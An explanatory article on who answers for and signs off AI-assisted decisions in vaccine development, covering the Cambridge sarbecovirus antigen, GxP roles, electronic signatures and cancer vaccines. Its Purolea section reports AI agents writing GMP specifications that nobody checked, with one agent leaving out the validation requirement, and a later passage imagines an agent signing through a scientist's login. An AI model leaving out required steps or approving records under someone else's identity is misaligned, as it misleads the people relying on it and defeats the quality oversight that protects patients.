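# Accountability, human oversight and sign-off for AI in vaccine development

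## How a vaccine is developed, where AI is used and who signs

Vaccine developers use artificial intelligence (AI) to choose what goes into a vaccine, plan and monitor trials, control manufacturing and sort reports of side effects. Accountability means that a named person or body must explain each decision and bear the consequences if it was a bad one. Human oversight is the ways people check, correct or overrule a model's output. Sign-off is the recorded approval of an output, document, batch or decision by an authorised person. Medicines law made named people or bodies responsible for most of the important decisions in vaccine development long before developers began using machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Much therefore depends on which of these people or bodies is responsible for approving a model's output.

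### The stages of development

A vaccine shows the immune system a harmless part of a germ, or carries genetic instructions the body uses to make that part. Developers first choose the part, called the antigen. Researchers at the University of Cambridge, for instance, used software to compute an antigen meant to work against a whole group of coronaviruses. The result helped them decide which molecules to make and inject into mice.

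Animal studies test whether the antigen triggers antibodies and whether the product does harm. Pathology laboratories use image-recognition models to find and measure abnormal tissue on slides from these studies. The pathologist's reading of the slides helps determine the first dose given to people.

Trials in people usually run in three phases. In Phase 1, a few dozen volunteers receive the vaccine, mainly so that investigators can look for harm and compare doses. Phase 2 includes hundreds of people. Phase 3 enrols thousands or tens of thousands and tests whether the vaccine prevents disease or, where a good vaccine already exists, whether it produces an antibody response at least as strong as that vaccine does. Pfizer has described using a machine-learning tool, Smart Data Query, to find errors and inconsistencies in the records of its COVID-19 vaccine trial. The tool's output informed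 the decision that the data were clean enough to analyse.

Manufacturers have to turn a laboratory recipe into a process that gives the same product every time. GSK worked with Siemens and Atos on a "digital twin" of the process for making an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. The twin is a computer model that runs alongside the real process, and its predictions inform decisions on whether to adjust the settings.

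The developer files all this evidence with a regulator, such as the European Medicines Agency (EMA) or the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether to license the vaccine. FDA reviewers have had a language-model assistant called Elsa since June 2025. They can use it to summarise reports of side effects, and the summaries inform their assessment of benefit and risk.

Even after a vaccine is licensed, someone must confirm that each batch meets its specification before it can be used. On some filling lines for injectable medicines, cameras with machine-learning software inspect the vials for cracks and stray particles. The results inform decisions about whether to discard a vial and, based on the number of rejects, whether to release the batch.

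Safety monitoring goes on for as long as people receive the vaccine. In 2020 the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), bought AI software to help process the many side-effect reports it expected about COVID-19 vaccines. Software of this kind codes and sorts reports, and its output influences which possible side effects a human assessor investigates.

Most of these stages have their own code of "good practice", and the industry calls the codes GxP, where x stands for the letter that varies. Good laboratory practice (GLP) governs safety studies in animals and in the laboratory, good clinical practice (GCP) governs trials, good manufacturing practice (GMP) governs production and batch release, and good pharmacovigilance practice (GVP) governs safety monitoring. None of these codes covers the choice of an antigen, so the use of AI that attracts the most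 publicity has the least formal sign-off. This is partly reasonable, because a poor antigen still has to get through animal studies and three phases of trials before it reaches the public, whereas a report of a rare side effect that a sorting model wrongly ranks last may not be checked again.

### The Cambridge sarbecovirus vaccine

In June 2026 the South China Morning Post ran an Agence France-Presse story headlined *First AI-designed ‘universal vaccine’ tested in humans* (2026). The vaccine, pEVAC-PS, comes from the University of Cambridge and its spin-out company DIOSynVax. It targets the sarbecoviruses, the group that includes SARS-CoV-2 (the cause of COVID-19), the virus behind the SARS epidemic of 2002–2003, and many relatives in bats. In its release, the university described a "super antigen" that the team had designed with machine learning from all the available genetic sequences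 of the group. Gavi's explainer for a general audience, *World’s first AI‑designed vaccine explained* (2026), went further and called the key component "designed entirely by AI".

The scientific account of the design, *A computationally designed antigen eliciting broad humoral responses against SARS-CoV-2* (Vishwanath, Carnell and colleagues, 2023), describes a much larger role for people. In June 2020 the team downloaded the spike protein sequences of all known sarbecoviruses, removed poor and redundant ones, and cut the rest down to the receptor-binding domain, the piece of the spike that attaches to human cells. Software arranged these sequences in a family tree and computed a single new sequence as close as possible to every virus on it. The team labelled this core design T2_13.

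From there the researchers made the choices. Laboratories had already mapped in detail where three suitable antibodies bind. Two of them, S309 and CR3022, bind to patches of the protein that vary little among sarbecoviruses, while B38 binds to a patch that varies a great deal. The researchers made versions of the core design with one or another of these patches copied exactly from a natural virus. They also added an attachment point for a sugar molecule to two versions, so that the sugar would cover the variable patch and leave the stable ones exposed. They took this idea from viruses such as hepatitis C, which use sugars to hide from the immune system. A program then calculated where the sugar would disturb the protein least.

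To choose between the candidates, the team immunised mice in groups of six and measured how well their antibodies bound to the spikes of four viruses. The core design did not do significantly better than a fragment copied from SARS-CoV-2, though with six mice per group the test could have missed a modest advantage. Adding the sugar to the version with the S309 patch significantly improved binding to two of the four spikes. The researchers picked the resulting version, T2_17, because it had the best or second-best median result on all four. They later tested it in guinea pigs, tested DNA from a lot made to GMP standard in rabbits, and took T2_17 into Phase 1.

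The sequence that came directly from the software was therefore a starting point, and T2_17 improved on it because of edits that people had worked out from published antibody structures. It is also debatable whether the software should be called "AI". For the design work, Vishwanath and colleagues list programs that build family trees and model protein structures, using statistical and physical methods that biologists would not ordinarily call machine learning. The label matters in practice because a company that lists its AI models, so that somebody answers for each, has to decide whether to include programs like these.

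The claim to be first needs similar care. The university claims only that no vaccine "whose active component was designed entirely by computer simulations" had reached people before. An obvious rival is SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine that South Korea approved in June 2022 (Park, 2022, *SK Bioscience gets final approval for Korea's 1st COVID-19 vaccine*). The Institute for Protein Design's *COVID-19 vaccine with IPD nanoparticles wins full approval abroad* describes it as the world's first computationally designed protein medicine. Its maker announced Phase 1/2 results in November 2021, a month before the Cambridge trial enrolled anyone. But the Seattle scientists had designed the carrier, a self-assembling protein particle that displays 60 copies of a natural viral fragment, the receptor-binding domain. SKYCovione therefore refutes the looser claim that no computer-designed vaccine had been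 in people before, but not the university's narrower one.

An HIV vaccine from Janssen is harder to reconcile with the narrow claim. A genetic algorithm, which recombines candidate solutions and keeps the best, assembled its "mosaic" antigens from natural HIV sequences, and volunteers were receiving them by 2015. Whether the Cambridge antigen is still a first therefore depends on what "entirely" and "simulations" mean. The public trial registry entry, ISRCTN's *Phase I vaccine study of pEVAC-PS coronavirus vaccine* (2021), makes the uncontroversial claim that this was the first study of pEVAC-PS in people.

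People also decided how to give those first volunteers the vaccine, and set out the plan in the trial protocol, University Hospital Southampton NHS Foundation Trust's *Phase I Vaccine Study of pEVAC-PS* (2021). Six healthy adults would receive the lowest dose, 0.2 mg, twice, four weeks apart. If antibodies at least doubled in five or six of them, 12 more people would get the same dose. If antibodies doubled in only three or four, the investigators would try 0.4 mg and 0.8 mg. If they doubled in two or fewer, the investigators would try 0.8 mg and 1.2 mg. One "sentinel" volunteer in each group went first, and the others waited until staff had checked on that person the next day. By July 2023 the team had replaced the branching plan with four groups of nine, one for each dose, according to the ISRCTN entry. Thirty-nine people enrolled between December 2021 and September 2023.

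The trial measured harm and antibodies, but was too small to measure protection against disease. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Universal coronavirus vaccine clears first human safety trial*, the trial paper, published in the *Journal of Infection*, reported no serious adverse events. Volunteers reported 121 unsolicited events, all mild or moderate, and the investigators judged 23 of them to be possibly, probably or definitely related to the vaccine. One person in the lowest-dose group had seven severe symptoms, which the investigators attributed to a coincidental case of COVID-19.

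The antibody results were weaker. Levels were modest at every dose and did not clearly rise with the dose. The two higher-dose groups each showed a significant gain in neutralising activity (the ability of antibodies to block infection of cells) against one variant, Omicron BA.1 in one group and Delta in the other. Activity against the original SARS virus, which the design had specifically targeted, did not change. Pharmaphorum's *First human trial backs AI-designed 'universal' vaccine* quotes the trial researchers as writing that the vaccine had not shown "broad or robust neutralising activity". The researchers did find antibodies that recognised shared regions of the viruses, including the S309 patch, in blood from six participants. This gives the design idea some support, but it falls well short of supporting the statement by the scientific lead, Jonathan Heeney, in the university's release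 that the vaccines "will continue to provide protection" as viruses mutate.

With only 39 participants, the trial was too small to support the same release's claim that it "proves the safety" of the new way of designing vaccines. If the true rate of serious harm is *p*, the chance that none of the 39 suffers it is (1 − *p*)³⁹, which stays above one in twenty until *p* reaches about 7 per cent. The trial was enough to justify a larger one, which is the purpose of Phase 1, and the university plans a Phase 2 trial in a bigger and more varied population.

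### Who already answers for what

The roles in the table exist whether or not a developer uses AI. Their titles vary between countries, and the Qualified Person role exists in Europe but not in the United States.

| Role | Stage | Answers for | Signs, decides or can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study director | Animal and laboratory safety studies | The conduct of one study and its report | Signs the study plan and the final report |
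| Sponsor | Trials | Starting, managing and financing the trial, including work that contractors do | Approves the protocol; reports serious unexpected reactions to the regulator; can halt the trial |
| Investigator | Trials | The conduct of the trial at a site and the medical care of its volunteers | Signs the protocol; judges whether the vaccine caused an adverse event; can withdraw a volunteer |
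| Ethics committee | Trials | An independent judgement that the trial protects its participants | Approves the trial before it starts, and major changes to it |
| Data safety monitoring board | Trials, mostly larger ones | Independent review of results as they accumulate | Recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial |
| Quality unit | Manufacturing | Quality decisions, separately from the production staff | Approves or rejects procedures, materials and batches |
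| Qualified Person | Batch release | Compliance of each batch with GMP and with its licence or trial approval | Certifies the batch; without the certificate nobody may release it |
| Person responsible for safety monitoring | After licensing | The company's system for collecting and assessing side-effect reports | Oversees the system and acts as the regulators' contact |

EU law calls the last of these people the "qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance", a title easily confused with "Qualified Person". The Qualified Person checks whether a factory made a batch correctly, whereas the person responsible for pharmacovigilance monitors what happens to people after they receive it.

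The sponsor of the Cambridge vaccine's trial was University Hospital Southampton NHS Foundation Trust, and the chief investigator was Saul Faust of the University of Southampton. The protocol's signature page has one line for each of them. By signing, the chief investigator agreed to follow the protocol, publish the findings and explain any discrepancies or serious breaches. Heeney, whose laboratory had led the design work, is listed in the protocol as a non-clinical co-investigator and has no line on that page. The sponsor and the chief investigator accepted the antigen as it was, regardless of what software had helped to produce it.

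Several people could stop the trial. If an investigator thought that even one serious event was possibly related to the vaccine, all further doses would be halted. A safety committee would then review the case, and the sponsor would have to apply to the regulator before dosing resumed. The committee had at least three members and was a small, local counterpart of a data safety monitoring board. Its chair worked at the same university as the chief investigator. Serious events had to be reported to the sponsor within 24 hours. The sponsor then had 15 days to report an unexpected reaction to the MHRA and the ethics committee, or seven days if it was fatal or life-threatening.

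Heeney's laboratory in Cambridge also ran the antibody tests. The trial was open-label, meaning that nobody hid who had received what, and the laboratory could tell which dose group each blood sample came from. The laboratory needed the sponsor's written approval before testing each batch. Such arrangements are common in small early trials, but they meant that the people who had designed the antigen also measured how well it worked.

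### Why vaccines are a demanding case

Most medicines go to people who are ill and may accept some risk in return for relief, but vaccines go mainly to healthy people, many of them children, who might never have caught the disease. Volunteers in the first trials have the least to gain. According to its ISRCTN entry, the pEVAC-PS trial had no known benefits for participants. An error that a cancer specialist might tolerate in a model for choosing treatments could be unacceptable in one that helps to set a vaccine dose.

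A hypothetical side effect that affects one recipient in 100,000 would probably not appear in a Phase 3 trial. SKYCovione's had 4,037 participants, and even if all of them had received the new vaccine (some received a comparison vaccine), the chance of seeing at least one case would have been about 4 per cent. Among ten million recipients, about 100 would have the side effect. Only safety monitoring after launch can find harm that rare, so a model that filters safety reports is filtering the first available evidence of it.

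Vaccines are also biological products. Manufacturers grow most of them, or their ingredients, in living cells, which do not behave identically from one run to the next. Even the DNA for the Cambridge team's animal studies was grown in *E. coli* bacteria. Two batches made by the same process can differ in ways that matter, and laboratory tests may not catch every difference. Many countries therefore have a state laboratory examine samples or test records from each batch before release, a check not required for ordinary tablets. A model trained on past batches may one day be applied to a batch unlike any of them, with nothing in its output to show that the prediction is unreliable.

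Epidemics rush developers and change the data while they work. The Cambridge team fixed its designs in June 2020, before any of the main variants had appeared. According to the Brighter Side of News account, the first dose group joined during the Omicron BA.1 wave, the second during BA.2 and BA.5, and the later ones as the XBB variants spread. Prior immunity therefore differed between groups, which made the doses hard to compare. The trial also changed its entry rules. At first it excluded anyone with signs of an earlier SARS-CoV-2 infection. By July 2023 it excluded only people infected in the previous 180 days, and it accepted people with three earlier vaccine doses as well as those with two. A model trained on the volunteers of December 2021 would have been a poor guide to those of 2023. Specialists call this kind of change drift. In an epidemic it can occur within months, when developers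 have the least time to retest a model.

### The four documents on AI

Four recent documents address AI in ways relevant to this work. As of December 2026, only one of them, the EU AI Act, is legislation.

In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on using AI to support regulatory decisions about drugs and biological products, including vaccines. The draft sets out a method for grading a model's risk according to how the model is used. FDA guidance does not bind companies, even in its final form, and this draft does not cover the discovery stage, when the Cambridge antigen was created.

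The EMA and the FDA jointly published ten principles of good AI practice in January 2026, covering medicines from early research to safety monitoring. These too are advice, written in general terms, and each agency can build more detailed guidance on them.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft of Annex 22, which would be the first annex to the EU's GMP guide devoted to AI. Its proposal to keep language models out of critical manufacturing tasks has caused disagreement. The annex was still a draft on 4 November 2026. Once it is final, inspectors will be able to require manufacturers who supply the EU to follow it.

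The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024. Its duties take effect in stages and are heaviest for uses it classes as high-risk. The Act exempts AI built and used solely for scientific research, and its high-risk list does not include making medicines or monitoring their safety, so the GxP rules matter more for most of the uses described here.

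## Accountability and sign-off

Suppose a company has tested a new vaccine in 60 volunteers at doses of 10, 30 and 100 micrograms and must choose one dose for Phase 2. A statistician fits a machine-learning model to the antibody results, and the model recommends 30 micrograms. A safety physician reads the analysis and raises no objection. The head of clinical development approves the dose. A year later, the Phase 2 results show that people over 65 respond poorly to 30 micrograms and would probably have done better on 100.

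### Who is accountable for the dose

The head of clinical development is accountable and has to explain to the company, and through it to the regulator, why 30 micrograms looked right at the time. That duty applies even if the choice was sound on the evidence available, but the head faces consequences, perhaps losing the job, only if it was careless. Organisations can also be accountable, and the regulator will expect the sponsor to answer for the trial, whoever inside the company approved the dose.

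Responsibility is shared more widely than accountability. Everyone with a task in the analysis was responsible for doing it, and anyone whose work contributed to the bad result may deserve some of the blame. If the statistician dropped the few volunteers over 65 as outliers without mentioning it, that is the statistician's responsibility. The head of clinical development can delegate the model fitting but is still accountable for relying on the result.

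Legal liability can arise without a bad decision. If a Phase 2 volunteer has a severe reaction, the sponsor may owe compensation even if everyone chose the dose carefully. A dose that is too weak may delay the company by a year without giving anyone a legal claim.

A statistician, a contractor or a language model might have written the dose rationale, the document that makes the case for 30 micrograms. Writing it does not give anyone the authority to choose the dose, and reviewing it may not either. The safety physician's silence counted as approval only if the company's procedures allowed the physician to stop the decision.

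A recorded sign-off is good evidence of who is accountable, but the company would still have to answer for the dose if nobody had signed. The record can also name someone who never made the decision, as it would if an assistant signed with the boss's password.

### The Purolea warning letter

The FDA inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a homeopathic drug manufacturer in Livonia, Michigan, from 28 to 30 October 2025. It then issued a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), dated 2 April 2026. According to Hubmayr's *What You're Not Told by AI*, a post on the engineering society ISPE's blog, this was the first FDA warning letter on GMP to cite inappropriate use of AI.

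The owner told the inspectors that the firm used AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents had created product specifications, procedures and master production or control records. A specification sets the limits a product must meet, and a master record is the template staff follow to make and document each batch, so a mistake in either can affect every batch of that product.

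Purolea had not checked that these documents were accurate and complied with GMP. The FDA treated this as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), the paragraph of the US Code of Federal Regulations that makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications. The quality unit had also failed to ensure that the firm established or followed procedures, reviewed batch records before release and had adequate production and process controls.

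The inspectors also found that Purolea had distributed its products without process validation, the documented proof that a manufacturing process works as intended. The FDA cited 21 CFR 211.100, which covers production and process controls. The owner replied that she did not know about the requirement because the AI agent had never told her about it.

If the firm resumes production and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised human representative of the quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". The FDA based this demand on section 501(a)(2)(B) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, under which a drug counts as adulterated if it is not made in line with GMP. It also cited 211.22 and 211.100 again.

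AI was only one of the problems. The inspectors saw insects, filth and leaves in several parts of the building. Purolea had released products without testing them for microbes, and it had relied on suppliers' certificates without checking that the suppliers' tests were reliable. Two of its products, for shingles and genital herpes, were unapproved new drugs. The FDA would have had ample grounds for a warning letter even if a person had written every document. Purolea had stopped production by the time of the letter, but unexpired products were still in distribution, and the agency wanted to know how the firm would verify their quality.

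Purolea did not make vaccines, but the same rule applies to companies that do. The FDA pointed out that nothing in the Act exempts homeopathic drugs from the requirements on adulteration, and nothing exempts vaccines either. US law treats a vaccine as both a drug and a biological product, so vaccine factories must follow the GMP regulations that Purolea broke as well as further rules for biological products. Most vaccine manufacture for Phase 1 trials is exempt from the detailed regulations in Part 211 but not from section 501(a)(2)(B), so the requirement for human clearance arguably extends to those early batches.

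The letter gives the agency's interpretation of existing law in one firm's case and does not bind other companies as a regulation does. It concerns manufacturing, so a company that lets a model choose an antigen or a Phase 2 dose does not need the quality unit's clearance under 211.22.

Lawyers and industry writers have read the letter as applying an existing standard to AI. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, interviewed Kalie Richardson, an attorney at Hyman, Phelps & McNamara, who did not think the agency objected to drafting documents with AI. She thought the problem was that nobody had reviewed the drafts and nobody at the firm knew enough about GMP to spot the errors. Hubmayr blames automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Richardson's explanation fits the facts better because the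 owner did not know that process validation was a legal requirement, so her signature on the same documents would have changed very little.

Many vaccine developers hire contract manufacturers. The FDA regards contractors as extensions of the manufacturer, so the developer is answerable for a contractor's unreviewed AI output. Hubmayr therefore recommends that the quality agreement between them cover which uses of AI are allowed, how people oversee those uses and what the developer may audit.

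The words "any output" are harder to apply in a vaccine factory than at Purolea. A quality unit can read every procedure an AI agent drafts, but it cannot individually approve an inspection camera's results for thousands of vials. The FDA was writing to a firm whose agents produced documents, and it probably did not mean to forbid automated inspection. But it did not explain when approving the system can replace approving each output.

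### What a signature attests

In the US, 21 CFR Part 11, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR, 1997), requires a signed electronic record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. For example, the statistician could sign the dose rationale as author, the safety physician as reviewer and the head of clinical development as approver, and an inspector could see years later what each signature meant.

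Each electronic signature belongs to one person, whose identity the company must verify beforehand, and nobody else may use it. Unless the signature relies on biometrics, it needs at least two components, such as a user name and a password. The system must link it to the signed record so that nobody can easily transfer it to another record. Companies must also have written policies that hold people "accountable and responsible for actions initiated under their electronic signatures". An AI agent that approved a document through a scientist's login would break these rules, even on the scientist's instructions.

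Part 11 covers electronic records that FDA regulations require or that companies must submit to the agency, so it would not normally cover an internal memo on why a company shortlisted certain antigens. The rules also cannot ensure that signers read what they sign. After one full login, a person can sign a series of records in the same session by entering only a password each time.

In the EU, the Qualified Person's certificate carries great legal weight but covers only whether the batch complies with GMP and the marketing authorisation. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU's GMP guide, makes the company that holds the authorisation ultimately responsible for the product's safety, quality and efficacy. If a model had led the company to choose too weak a dose and regulators had licensed it, the Qualified Person would still be right to certify every compliant batch.

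The Qualified Person must personally ensure that the manufacturing licence permits the certification, that the batch meets any extra national requirements and that a register records the certificate. The annex lists 21 further points that trained staff or outside parties may check on the Qualified Person's behalf, including whether the manufacturing and testing processes are still validated. The Qualified Person has to rely on the company's quality system, but the annex calls for continuing assurance that this reliance is "well founded". The Qualified Person must also know in detail the steps they take responsibility for. If several Qualified Persons share responsibility for a batch, they must agree in a document who covers what.

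The study director in an animal or laboratory safety study makes a broader statement. US good laboratory practice rules (21 CFR Part 58) describe this person as the single point of study control, with overall responsibility for conducting the study and for interpreting and reporting its results. Under the OECD's principles, which many other countries follow, the study director signs the final report to accept responsibility for the validity of the data. If the pathologist used image-recognition software to count damaged cells, that signature covers the counts, so the study director needs to know how the laboratory tested the software.

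### A sample record for an antigen shortlist

A company chooses an antigen before any of the GxP codes apply, so if it wants sign-off at that stage, it has to design its own record. This example concerns a hypothetical norovirus vaccine.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Which 4 of 60 designed antigens should the laboratory make and test in mice? |
| Model and version | Ranking model, version 2.3, unchanged since 9 March 2026. Training data: antibody-binding results published up to June 2025 |
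| Evidence seen | Scores for all 60 designs. Predicted structures of the top 12. A test on 30 other designs that the laboratory had already measured: 12 of the 30 bound the reference antibodies, including 7 of the model's top 10 |
| Limits | The model predicts binding, not protection. Only 11 training examples came from the GII.17 group of strains, so its scores for that group are unreliable |
| Alternatives rejected | Design 14, ranked second, because it is likely to clump in storage. Design 22, ranked ninth, takes its place and adds cover for GII.17. Choosing by similarity to natural strains alone would have given two of the same four |
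| Signer | Name, head of antigen design, 14 April 2026, 15:20 |
| Meaning of signature | Approval: "I have examined this evidence, I had the authority to reject the shortlist, and I will answer for the choice." The computational lead signs separately as author of the analysis |

The test result includes the figure for all 30 designs because "7 of the top 10" would mean little if most designs bound the antibodies anyway. Later readers can use the limits to decide where to look first if the mice respond badly. The rejected alternatives are the best evidence that the signer exercised some judgement. If a signer never departed from the model's ranking in a year of records, the model may be excellent, or the signer may have stopped checking its rankings.

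The published paper on T2_17, the Cambridge team's sarbecovirus antigen, would provide the information for most of these lines, including the reasons for preferring it to the other designs. But a paper's author list, which records who contributed to the work, does not identify the person who could have refused to take T2_17 forward.

### Does a person have to sign?

In the May 2026 opinion piece *AI And Drug Development Decisions*, Hayes-Mota, a bioethicist at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, imagines asking a drug company who is responsible for a target that AI has selected. The chief data officer points to the chief scientific officer, who points to the model's developers, who say that they built a tool and the scientists make the decisions. Hayes-Mota proposes that "a specific human being" review and sign off each AI-assisted decision that development depends on. The article names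 no company that has behaved this way, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

One argument for the proposal is that a person must sign because somebody has to be accountable for decisions that affect people's health, and a model cannot be. To be accountable for a decision, one must be able to explain it, have been able to decide otherwise and be open to sanction. On this view, a model meets none of these conditions.

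The claim that a model cannot explain itself is the easiest to doubt. A language model can produce a fluent case for a 30-microgram dose, possibly a clearer one than the executive who approved it could. The model's explanation may not match the computation that produced the recommendation, but people also make up reasons after the fact. Some models might already qualify as accountable if accountability required only a good explanation.

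Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could ever have decided otherwise, but sign-off needs only a practical test of whether the signer had the authority, time and information to refuse. Engineers can set a model to withhold a recommendation when its data are thin, but they choose the threshold, and the model has no authority over the trial. Human signers can also fail this test. A head of clinical development who first sees the recommendation an hour before the vials must be ordered has no real opportunity to choose 100 micrograms instead. The signature would be valid, but it would be weak evidence of who made the decision.

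The clearest difference between people and models is that people can be sanctioned. A company can retrain or delete a model, but the model has no licence, salary or liberty to lose, and nobody has shown that deleting it would punish it. But organisations can be sanctioned too. The FDA warned Purolea that it might seize products or seek an injunction, and a hospital trust sponsored the Cambridge vaccine's trial. So this difference shows only that a person or an organisation must be accountable.

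Hayes-Mota's circle of executives shows why an individual should be named. When only the company is accountable, everyone in it can assume that somebody else did the checking, whereas a person who expects to have to explain the dose has a reason to examine it first. But a single signature can make a collective failure look like one person's fault, and a signer who fears blame may turn down good recommendations. Hayes-Mota also holds board members accountable for approving the strategy that funds the AI systems. This is compatible with having a named signer as long as the board answers for the decision to use AI in choosing doses and the signer answers for the particular dose.

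The argument also allows more than one person to sign. The Cambridge trial protocol had two signature lines, and Qualified Persons can share responsibility for a batch if they record how it is divided. For the Phase 2 dose, the statistician can sign for the analysis and the physician for the safety assessment. But one person should sign for the choice of 30 micrograms, because if two people both approved "the dose", each could claim to have relied on the other.

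A signer can explain a decision without understanding the inner workings of every tool that contributed to it. A Qualified Person can certify a batch without knowing how the software in a particle counter works, provided there is good evidence that the counter is accurate. Similarly, the head of clinical development should be able to explain, without following the model's internal calculations, which volunteers' data went into the model, how well it predicted results that were not used to build it, why 10 and 100 micrograms looked worse, and what finding would have changed the decision.

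This answer works only when the tests are good. A laboratory can check a particle counter against beads of known size just before using it, but nobody can check a prediction about protection in people over 65 until enough of them have received the vaccine. The MHRA's *Draft guideline on individualised mRNA cancer immunotherapies* notes that a model's transparency also affects how much validation it needs. If a model is opaque and its tests are limited, the signer cannot explain why anyone should trust it, and the objection succeeds. The signer should then refuse to sign, or choose the dose on other evidence.

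### Individualised cancer vaccines

Sign-off is hardest to arrange when a model makes a new choice for every patient, as with individualised cancer vaccines. Tumour mutations can produce altered protein fragments called neoantigens. An individualised vaccine carries instructions for a selection of the patient's neoantigens, so that the immune system learns to attack cells that display them. Although these products are commonly called vaccines, the MHRA does not count them as vaccines in law and currently classes them as gene therapies.

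Intismeran autogene, from Merck and Moderna, is the first individualised neoantigen therapy based on mRNA to succeed in a Phase 3 trial, according to ESMO's *First positive phase III trial data for an individualised mRNA-based neoantigen therapy* (2026). The participants had melanoma that surgeons had completely removed. Adding intismeran to the cancer drug pembrolizumab reduced the risk of recurrence or death by 42 per cent compared with pembrolizumab alone (Steinzor, *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%*, 2026).

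*Individualized Neoantigen Therapy (INT)*, a presentation by a Merck executive (Krepler, 2025), describes how the companies make the therapy. A clinic takes tumour and blood samples, a laboratory sequences them, and an "automated bioinformatics algorithm" designs the product, which the factory then makes, releases and ships. The process takes roughly six weeks. The algorithm picks up to 34 neoantigens that it predicts are most likely to provoke an immune response, according to *Advancing the Fight Against Cancer through mRNA & AI*, a Moderna blog post (Holen, 2023). In the Phase 2b trial, 91 per cent of patients received all 34 and none received fewer than nine, according to the review *Artificial intelligence for translational personalized neoantigen cancer vaccine development*. The makers released 106 of 107 products.

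Krepler shows a release step after manufacture but no human approval between the algorithm's design and the start of production. Holen describes software that coordinates quality assurance and other work on each patient's batch, but does not mention anyone approving the targets. Merck and Moderna may have internal checks they have not described, but on the public evidence they rely on an approved procedure and a release decision for each batch.

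The Phase 2b report calls the algorithm "deterministic", according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Machine Learning–Designed Individualized Neoantigen Therapy Improves Recurrence-Free Survival in Resected Melanoma* (2026). The same sequencing data should therefore always give the same targets, which makes it feasible to test one version thoroughly and approve it once. In 2023 Holen wrote that the algorithm had the potential to learn over time from patients' results. If it changed between patients, the approval would no longer cover the version in use. In its February 2025 draft, the MHRA notes that continuously learning algorithms are not currently compatible with UK medical device regulations.

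Under that draft, one marketing authorisation could cover the whole predefined process, and each patient's product would be a batch. Developers would record which version of the AI selected each batch's targets. The section on product design was the least popular, with seven of the 13 respondents to that question in favour, and some critics wanted GMP, not device law, to govern target selection. In its *Response to consultation feedback on Draft guideline on individualised mRNA cancer immunotherapies*, the MHRA supported using GMP where the purpose is manufacturing. It also promised more detail on release by the Qualified Person and asked for a record of why the developer designed each patient's product as it did. Software could generate this record, so the requirement does not amount to human sign-off of each selection. The law firm CMS expected the final guideline later in 2026.

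Cost is not a strong reason against having a person sign each selection. At commercial scale, makers would produce tens of thousands of single-patient batches, according to PharmaVoice. Half an hour of review for each of 20,000 patients a year would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time jobs.

A stronger reason is that the reviewer would have little to add. Xinhua's *AI offers new route to cancer vaccines, but hurdles remain* (2026) explains that current tools can help predict whether a protein fragment will bind to the molecule that displays it to immune cells, but even strong binding does not guarantee an immune response. An oncologist who swapped the algorithm's 30th choice for its 41st would usually be guessing. Such swaps could also weaken the case for the product, because the Phase 3 result supports the selection procedure used in the trial.

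Approving the procedure once cannot catch a mistake that affects a single patient, such as a mix-up of samples. Respondents to the MHRA's consultation also worried that a badly chosen target could lead the immune system to attack healthy tissue. The MHRA acknowledges that the risk to a patient who receives somebody else's product is not yet understood. For each patient, a person can usefully check that the samples are the right ones and contain enough tumour, that the factory used the approved software version, and that safety screening found no target too similar to a healthy protein.

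It therefore makes sense to have one signature for the procedure and another for each batch. The person who approves the procedure is responsible for the algorithm, its test results and the limits within which staff may use it. The Qualified Person, or the quality unit in the United States, attests that staff followed the procedure for this patient and that the data fell within those limits. If the data fell outside them, for example because the tumour yielded too few usable targets, a named specialist decides what to do and records the reason. This also fits a reasonable reading of the Purolea letter, because an authorised person clears every product without re-judging 34 predictions. In urgent cases the MHRA would let a clinic give the product before some tests were complete, and the batch record should then show which results the signer had not seen.

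The University of Oxford has a similar project at an earlier stage, the UK Cancer Vaccine AI Scientist and Supercomputing Project, which received a further £8 million in October 2026. According to Xinhua, it combines AI tools for selecting targets with automated laboratory experiments, under the guidance of oncologists. "Guidance" could mean approving each patient's targets or only advising on how the software should rank them, and the article does not name anyone who signs off. It quotes the MHRA's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, as saying that "it will always be a human making the final decision", but he was talking about the agency's own review of trial applications. The Oxford team plans to develop automated systems that make the vaccines close to patients, and to run a Phase 1 trial. With production so close to patients, the team will need to decide in advance who can stop a batch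 before it is injected.

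## Context of use and model risk

Anyone who signs off on a decision based on a model needs to know that somebody has tested the model well enough for that use. A model that picks antigens for a mouse study can save months of laboratory work even if it is wrong half the time, but the same error rate would be dangerous in a model used to choose which vaccine batches to release. Regulators therefore recommend that companies grade each use of a model by risk and match the amount of testing to the grade.

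The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) contains the most detailed version of this method. The draft guidance covers AI that produces information for decisions about a medicine's safety, effectiveness or quality, whether the FDA makes the decision or a company makes it under FDA rules. It excludes drug discovery. It also excludes uses that only make office work more efficient, such as drafting a submission, provided they do not affect patient safety, product quality or the reliability of study results. Purolea's AI agents wrote drug specifications, so the office-work exclusion would not have covered them.

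The FDA took the main ideas from an engineering standard for physics-based computer models of medical devices. The aim is to establish a model's "credibility", which the agency defines as trust, backed by evidence, in the model's performance in a particular context of use. A company therefore cannot carry credibility over from one task to another.

### The seven steps

The company begins by defining the question of interest, the specific question, decision or concern that the model addresses. The FDA illustrates this with Drug A, an imaginary medicine that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, but the results showed that some were at low risk. The sponsor now wants to send low-risk participants home, so the question of interest is which participants are at low risk.

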